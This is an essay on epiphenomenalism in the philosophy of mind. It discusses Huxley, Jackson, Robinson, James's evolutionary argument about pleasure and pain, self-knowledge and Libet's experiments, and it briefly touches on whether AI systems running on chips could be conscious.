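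Kleiner and Ludwig call consciousness dynamically relevant if it changes how a system develops. Engineers design computer chips to follow a fixed computation, and check that they do. Kleiner and Ludwig infer that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems that run on such chips are not conscious, because consciousness could not change what the chips do. A functionalist can reply that consciousness may be part of the computation, in which case a chip that follows the computation exactly does not exclude it.

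A made-up experiment illustrates the scope of Kleiner and Hartmann's argument. A person is shown a faint flash on each of 100 trials and asked to press a button if it was visible. Brain activity A occurs on 50 trials, and the person presses on 48 of those and on 3 of the others. Brain activity B occurs on all 100. One theory links the experience of the flash to A, and another links it to B. Both theories fit the brain recordings and the 51 presses. The B theory only requires that the person also saw the flash on the other 49 trials without reporting it.

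The argument is right that the recordings and presses do not rule this out. But researchers also assume that people usually press the button when they see the flash and rarely press it otherwise, and with that assumption the results strongly favour the A theory. The assumption doesn't alter any physical event, so a researcher can accept both it and closure. Kleiner and Hartmann have therefore shown that experiments on consciousness depend on trusting people's reports, but not that closure is false.

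Kleiner and Hartmann anticipate an objection that draws on temperature. Two theories could agree about every molecule in a gas and disagree about which property of the molecules is its temperature, yet nobody thinks temperature is impossible to study. They answer that scientists can test thermodynamics, the large-scale theory of heat, without mentioning molecules, and any molecular account of temperature then has to fit thermodynamics. They add that, in statistical physics, the distribution of molecular states depends on the temperature.

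Long before anyone knew about neurons, people knew that burns hurt and that people in pain pull away and complain. A physicalist can say that an account of pain in terms of neurons has to fit these facts. This reply works if pain helps cause the complaints. Identity theorists and functionalists can say that it does, which gives them a reason to trust what people say about their experiences. Epiphenomenalists can't give that reason, because on their view a person who was burned would say "that hurt" even if the pain had been missing.

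## Accepting that consciousness does nothing

Georgiev and Kim both treat the idea that feelings have no effects as a sign that a theory is wrong, but epiphenomenalists accept it. On their view, the cook's brain causes the pain, opens the hand and makes the cook say "that hurt", while the pain has no physical effects.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people come to this view as a last resort. They find closure well supported and can't believe that the way a burn feels is just neural activity, so they conclude from Kim's argument that the feeling has no physical effects. Kim himself ended up close to this position, but only about the intrinsic qualities of experience.

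### Frogs and a French sergeant

Thomas Henry Huxley argued for the view from physiology in his 1874 address *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He started with reflexes. A man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back can't feel or move his legs, but they still draw up when someone tickles his feet. If an experimenter puts acetic acid on the side of a frog in the same condition, the frog lifts a hind leg and rubs the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog eventually uses the other one.

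A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can live for months, though it never feeds itself and seems blind and deaf. It still swims when thrown into water. If the hand it sits on slowly turns over, it climbs step by step to keep its balance. When something irritates its skin, it jumps, and it steers around a book between it and the light.

Huxley's human example was Sergeant F., a French soldier with a bullet wound to the left side of his skull. Every fifteen to thirty days he went into an abnormal state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. He dressed, smoked and went to bed at his usual times, but he did not react to pins or strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he wrote a letter to his general asking for a medal. His doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, and F. carried on writing on the next. The last sheet held only his signature, but he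 "read" it from the top and made corrections where the words would have been.

Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious, but he thought the frogs made it reasonable to assume that F. was not. From such cases he concluded that there is no evidence that consciousness ever changes how a body moves, in animals or in people. He compared consciousness to the whistle of a locomotive and the sound of a clock's bell. He wrote that the feeling of willing an action is only a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the action.

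The cases show at most that complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness, not that consciousness does nothing when it is present. People can find a light switch in the dark, but that doesn't mean sight is useless to them in daylight. F. also managed less well than a healthy man. He bumped into things in unfamiliar places and drank the vinegar. An opponent of Huxley could blame this on the missing consciousness, while Huxley could blame it on the brain injury.

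In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James pointed out that the argument can also be reversed. G. H. Lewes had reasoned that because feeling seems to guide the human brain, some feeling must guide the spinal cord too. James thought the two arguments could "mutually eat each other up to all eternity".

### Later defences

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, what it is like to see red. If so, the physical facts were not all the facts, and physicalism is false. Jackson then argued that it is possible for the extra features, the qualia, to have no physical effects.

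His claim is narrower than Huxley's, since he says only that the *hurtfulness* of the cook's pain makes no difference to the physical world. The pain could still open the hand through its other properties. He also leaves open that qualia affect other mental states, because it is otherwise hard to see how people become aware of them. This concession is of limited help. An awareness caused by the hurtfulness could not make the cook say "that hurt", because the hurtfulness would then affect the physical world.

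In *Rejecting Epiphobia*, Baysan distinguishes eight versions of epiphenomenalism, which differ in which mental states lack effects, whether they lack all effects or only physical ones, and whether they are causes in virtue of being mental. Baysan is not an epiphenomenalist but argues that most of these versions withstand the objection that they would deprive people of agency and of knowledge of their own minds. One version is a real problem, but Baysan thinks it is not the one at issue when critics reject a theory for leading to epiphenomenalism.

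William Robinson has defended a broader view than Jackson's since the early 1980s. According to the *Précis of William S. Robinson’s Epiphenomenal Mind*, a summary of his 2019 book, sensations, beliefs and pleasures all depend on the brain, but none of them helps cause what the brain or body does. His reasons differ in each case, so objections to his account of beliefs need not apply to his account of pain.

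In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Robinson adds an argument based on a remark by the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. Even a simple sensation, such as that of a patch of blue, comes with a very complicated nerve process, and the causes of behaviour are complicated nerve processes too. An interactionist has to say that the simple sensation causes the next complicated process, although a complicated process was already available to cause it. The argument is suggestive, but a simple event can set off a complicated one if the complexity is already in place, as when one push topples an elaborate arrangement of dominoes.

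Khan (2023), in *Epiphenomenalism from the Causal Exclusion Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, defends the view by arguing that only the properties of fundamental physics have causal powers and that closure leaves no room for others. Khan holds that qualia are real and occur only in certain organisms, but that they are "purely categorical", which means roughly that their whole nature lies in what they are like, not in what they do.

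If consciousness does nothing, that would explain why no instrument detects a quale, since instruments respond only to what things do. But nerve cells also respond only to what things do. If the painfulness of a cook's burn can't affect an instrument, it can't affect the nerves that move the cook's tongue either, and it is hard to see how the cook could ever have reported it.

### Knowing that it hurts

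Suppose the cook says "I am in terrible pain". Epiphenomenalists hold that the pain did not cause the words, and it seems the cook would have said them without it. The words then seem worthless as evidence of pain, even to the cook. The same goes for everything epiphenomenalists write about qualia, because a zombie would have written the same articles. Philosophers call the view self-stultifying because, if it is true, nobody seems to have any grounds for believing it.

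The usual reply is that one brain state causes both the pain and the words. Jackson illustrates this with newspapers. Someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won can be confident that *The Telegraph* reports the same result, because the match caused both reports, though neither paper copies the other. In the same way, a listener can reason from the cook's words back to a brain state, and from that state forward to a pain. Jackson used the example to explain how people know about other minds, but it could also explain how the cook's own words can be true.

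Robinson makes the reply precise by extending the two diagrams that distinguish interactionism from epiphenomenalism. In both, the brain state P₁ causes the pain, and P₂ now causes P₃, a later state that makes the cook speak. The diagrams differ only in what causes P₂, which is the pain for the interactionist and P₁ for the epiphenomenalist.

The pain does not cause P₃ directly in either diagram, and we cannot tell from P₃ which diagram is right. But in both, P₃ would not be occurring unless the pain had recently occurred. Robinson thinks this dependence is why the cook's report counts as knowledge on the interactionist's account. If so, it counts as knowledge on Robinson's own account too.

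He is right that people can know about things that have not affected them. A sailor can know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming before the storm has affected him. But sailors trust barometers because earlier storms did affect them, and they noticed that the needle had dropped each time. On the epiphenomenalist's view, no pain has ever affected anyone's brain, so no pain has contributed to anyone's confidence that pains go with certain brain states or words.

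Jackson came to the same conclusion about his newspapers. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that we know two reports have a common cause only because newspaper reports have affected us in the past. He proposes, as a rough rule, that our opinions should not go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires. Since he rejects interactionism, he holds that Mary's new knowledge of red has purely physical causes, so by his rule what she learns should not go beyond the physical. He therefore gave up his famous argument about Mary. He now thinks that seeing red is an unusually quick way of getting information about complicated relations in the world and the body, and that because it is so quick, the information seems to be about something non-physical.

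Michael Pauen made a similar point in 2006. Epiphenomenalists say that the laws linking brain states to feelings are independent of the laws of physics, so there could be a world with the same physics but without those linking laws. The table compares fifty burns in each world.

| | World with the linking laws | World without them |
|---|---|---|
| Burns that put the brain in state P₁ | 50 | 50 |
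| Times the cook says "that hurts" | 50 | 50 |
| Memory traces of having been hurt | 50 | 50 |
| Pains | 50 | 0 |

In the first world, the laws guarantee that the cook's words are correct every time. But the three rows that could serve as a record are the same in both worlds. Even a cook who knows that there is pain now can't use memory to establish that burns usually hurt, because the memories would be the same if they didn't.

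Alexander Staudacher replied that this is ordinary scepticism. Nobody can prove that they are not a brain in a vat, and physicists don't have to settle that question before they study tables. Robinson adds that physicalists face similar puzzles. For example, pain might be identical to a neural state combined with a phase of the moon, while memory depends on the neural state alone.

The comparison with the vat is weaker than it looks. People can say that tables best explain why they seem to see tables, but epiphenomenalists can't say that pains best explain why people believe in pains, because on their own theory neurons explain those beliefs. The moon example helps them less, since a physicalist can reject the moon as a needless complication. An epiphenomenalist who appeals to simplicity has to explain why the simplest theory isn't one without pains.

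David Chalmers offers a different defence: a person knows a present pain by being directly acquainted with it. The pain doesn't have to cause the belief, because it is part of the belief. The cook and the zombie say the same words, but only the cook's belief is justified in this way. This may well explain how the cook knows about the pain now, but it can't explain how the cook remembers yesterday's burn. It also gives nobody else a reason to believe the cook, who would say the same words without the acquaintance.

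Another puzzle is how the word "pain" could refer to something that has never influenced anyone's use of it. Robinson answers by describing how children learn such words. A child burns a finger, a parent says "that hurts", and the child's brain links the sound of the words to the brain state the burn has caused, which also causes a sensation. Later, the child says "it hurts" whenever their brain is in that state, and the words match the sensation that such burns normally cause in that child.

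This ensures that the words go with the right kind of feeling. But a child whose burns felt like tickles would learn to say "it hurts" on the same occasions, and those words would be just as correct. This account of how we learn the word "pain" gives it a meaning like "whatever feeling this state causes", but doesn't explain how a speaker could use the word to convey what the feeling is like.

So the common cause makes the cook's reports reliable, if the linking laws exist. Some philosophers think a reliable connection is enough for knowledge, and on their standard the reply succeeds. On a stricter standard, the cook also needs some reason to think the connection holds, which a common cause can't supply. Saad's exclusion problem, about which physical states cause the pain, is a further difficulty for a defence that relies so heavily on P₁.

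### Why burns feel bad

Georgiev argues that consciousness must have effects because it evolved. He takes the tools, musical instruments, carved statuettes and cave paintings left by early humans as proof that their experiences changed the physical world. People can also learn over several months to control a robotic arm through electrodes in the brain, which he thinks would be impossible if conscious minds did nothing.

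His own theorem undermines this use of the paintings. W(t), the state of the surroundings, includes the cave walls. In case 2, a painter who felt nothing would have painted the same bison in the same place. If the premises of the theorem were true, the caves would look exactly as they do, so their appearance can't show that a premise is false. An epiphenomenalist can say the same about the robotic arm, which responds to neural activity.

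Jackson's answer to the argument from evolution is that not every evolved trait is useful. A heavy coat slows a polar bear down, but polar bears evolved heavy coats because warm coats help them survive and a warm coat is bound to be heavy. Feelings might likewise be by-products of brain processes that help animals survive.

The Internet Encyclopedia calls this incomplete, because anyone can see why a thick coat has to be heavy, but nobody knows why a useful brain has to come with a mind. An epiphenomenalist can reply that the laws linking brain and mind make it so, and that every theory has to accept some laws as basic. That seems a fair answer to the question of why feelings exist.

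James raised the harder question of why harmful things usually feel bad and beneficial things usually feel good. Burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. Herbert Spencer had explained this by natural selection, since an animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water and die within minutes. James pointed out that this explanation works only if pleasure and pain influence what animals do. If they don't, he saw no reason why burning "might not give a thrill of delight", or why breathing might not be agony. There are exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but James thought they involved experiences that are not vital or not universal.

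The by-product reply doesn't help here, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in a population of 1,000 animals, half feel pain when burned and half feel pleasure, and that offspring inherit whichever feeling their parents have. Of the animals that pull away from heat, 90 per cent survive to breed, compared with 40 per cent of those that don't.

| | Pull away | Stay | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
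| *Feelings have no effects* | | | |
| 500 that feel pain | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 that feel pleasure | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| *Pain makes animals pull away, pleasure makes them stay* | | | |
| 500 that feel pain | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 500 that feel pleasure | 100 | 400 | 250 |

In the upper half of the table, selection leaves the two groups equal in size. In the lower half, the ratio of animals that feel pain to those that don't grows by a factor of 1.6 each generation, reaching about 110 to 1 after ten. Selection can therefore explain why burns hurt, but only if the pain makes a difference. The by-product reply would work equally well if burns felt delightful, so it can't explain why they hurt.

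Klein (*William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, 2019) thinks epiphenomenalists have not appreciated the depth of James's objection. On Klein's reading, James pointed to three signs that selection had shaped pleasures and pains: their patterns are inborn, correlate systematically with earlier brain states, and are universal among humans.

In the same article, James also argued that consciousness steers the brain. He thought that a brain complicated enough to respond to every slight change would behave almost at random unless something biased its responses, and he noted that people are most intensely conscious when they hesitate. This argument is less persuasive than his point about pleasure and pain. A brain can bias its own responses by physical means, for instance by strengthening connections that have led to food, and neurons are also unusually busy during hesitation.

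### Does anyone else explain the fit?

Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, calls the argument about pleasure and pain "formidable" and agrees that epiphenomenalists need to answer it. His answer begins with the brain's reward system, the processes that make an animal continue or repeat what it is doing. He proposes that "pleasure", in any possible world, refers to whatever such processes cause in consciousness. Selection favours animals whose reward systems respond to useful things, such as food, so useful things will cause pleasure even though the pleasure has no effects.

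Robinson's definition explains why we call the feeling that eating causes a pleasure, but it is less clear that it explains why eating causes that feeling. Suppose the linking laws had been different, and eating had caused the feeling people actually get from a burn. By Robinson's definition, that feeling would have been a pleasure. James was asking why eating doesn't feel like a burn, and no definition of "pleasure" can explain that.

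Robinson, drawing on Joseph Corabi, makes a better point when he asks whether anyone else can explain the fit. The lower half of the table rests on the assumption that pain makes animals pull away. An interactionist thinks a law of nature connects the two, and that law could have been different. In a world where pleasure made animals pull away, animals that felt pleasure when burned would behave just like real animals and survive just as well. So although selection can ensure that animals avoid fire, it can't ensure that they do so because of pain.

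Physicalists have a similar problem. Suppose pleasantness is identical to a neural property NE₁. Nobody could have worked this out from neurology alone, and for all anyone could tell beforehand, NE₁ might have turned out to be pain. In that case animals would seek out what hurts them and thrive on it. If this reasoning is right, Robinson says, physicalism explains the fit between what feels pleasant and what benefits an animal no better than epiphenomenalism does.

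Philosophers have recently begun to call the general fit between experiences and the physical states that go with them "psychophysical harmony". It covers beliefs about experience as well as pleasure and pain. For example, people who believe they are in pain generally are, which is a further coincidence on the epiphenomenalist's view. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue that such a fortunate match is evidence for the existence of God. Their argument requires some idea of how likely the match would be if God did not exist, but nobody knows how to assign probabilities to laws linking brains and feelings.

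Two views can explain the fit between feelings and behaviour without appealing to luck or God. A functionalist can say that a state is a pain partly because it gets animals to stop what they are doing, so a pain that made them carry on is impossible. An interactionist can say that pain makes animals pull away because of how it feels, and that no law could have attached that feeling to the behaviour that goes with enjoyment. Both deny that a feeling could stay the same while the behaviour accompanying it changed completely, but an epiphenomenalist has to accept that it could.

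Jackson would probably not be troubled by an unexplained harmony. He concedes that nobody understands how qualia fit into the scientific picture, and argues that evolution need not have equipped people to understand this. He imagines intelligent sea slugs whose science works well on the ocean floor. Their tougher-minded philosophers conclude that it must describe everything. People may be in a similar position. This is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it could equally excuse a gap in any other theory, so it doesn't favour his.

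### Isn't it obvious that pain makes people act?

For many people, the main objection to epiphenomenalism is that nobody can believe it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote that if his itching did not cause his scratching, it would be "the end of the world".

Epiphenomenalists answer that people can't directly see what causes what. Storms regularly follow a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't cause them. In Jackson's example, from a Western, Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The image of the fist doesn't move the image of the head, because the film and the projector produce both. As the Internet Encyclopedia points out, looking inward doesn't help either, because a person's experience would be the same whether or not epiphenomenalism was true.

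One event can regularly follow another without being caused by it, as a storm follows a fall in a barometer's needle. Anyone can test whether the needle causes the storm by turning it by hand, as Weismann tested whether injuries are inherited by cutting off the tails of mice, but there is no such test for pain. The comparison therefore shows only that pain could be like the needle. The reasons for thinking that it is have to come from causal closure, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and from the claim that pain is distinct from anything physical.

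The Internet Encyclopedia also notes that physicists accepted relativity even though it was counterintuitive. But relativity made predictions that Newton's theory did not, and they came true. Epiphenomenalism predicts the same movements and brain recordings as the identity theory. So someone can reasonably give up the belief that pain is non-physical if they are more certain that pain makes people let go of painful objects.

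A related worry is that epiphenomenalism turns people into spectators of their own bodies. Huxley disagreed. He called a greyhound free when it chases a hare it wants to catch, and unfree when a leash holds it back, even though its brain causes both the wanting and the running. Robinson adds that the brain is in a different state when a person raises an arm than when someone else lifts it, and that the two states can cause different feelings. The worry is weaker for Jackson's narrower version, since intentions could still move people and only the felt qualities of experience would do nothing.

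Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s seem to support epiphenomenalism more directly. Libet asked people to press a button whenever they felt like it and to note, from a dot moving round a clock face, when they first felt the urge. On average the urge came about 200 milliseconds before the press, but a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, the readiness potential, began about 500 milliseconds before it. Many people concluded that the brain had decided before the person felt the urge. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a model in which activity in the brain's motor system drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned at the moment of movement then produces a smooth build-up, even if nothing settled that the person would move until roughly 150 milliseconds before the press. This dispute is about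 when a conscious intention arises, and the answer wouldn't settle whether the intention does anything. If it arose a second before the movement, the neurons active at that moment would still seem sufficient for everything that followed, and Kim could ask what the intention added. If it arose late, it could still help to cause the last stage of the movement, even if earlier brain activity had caused it.
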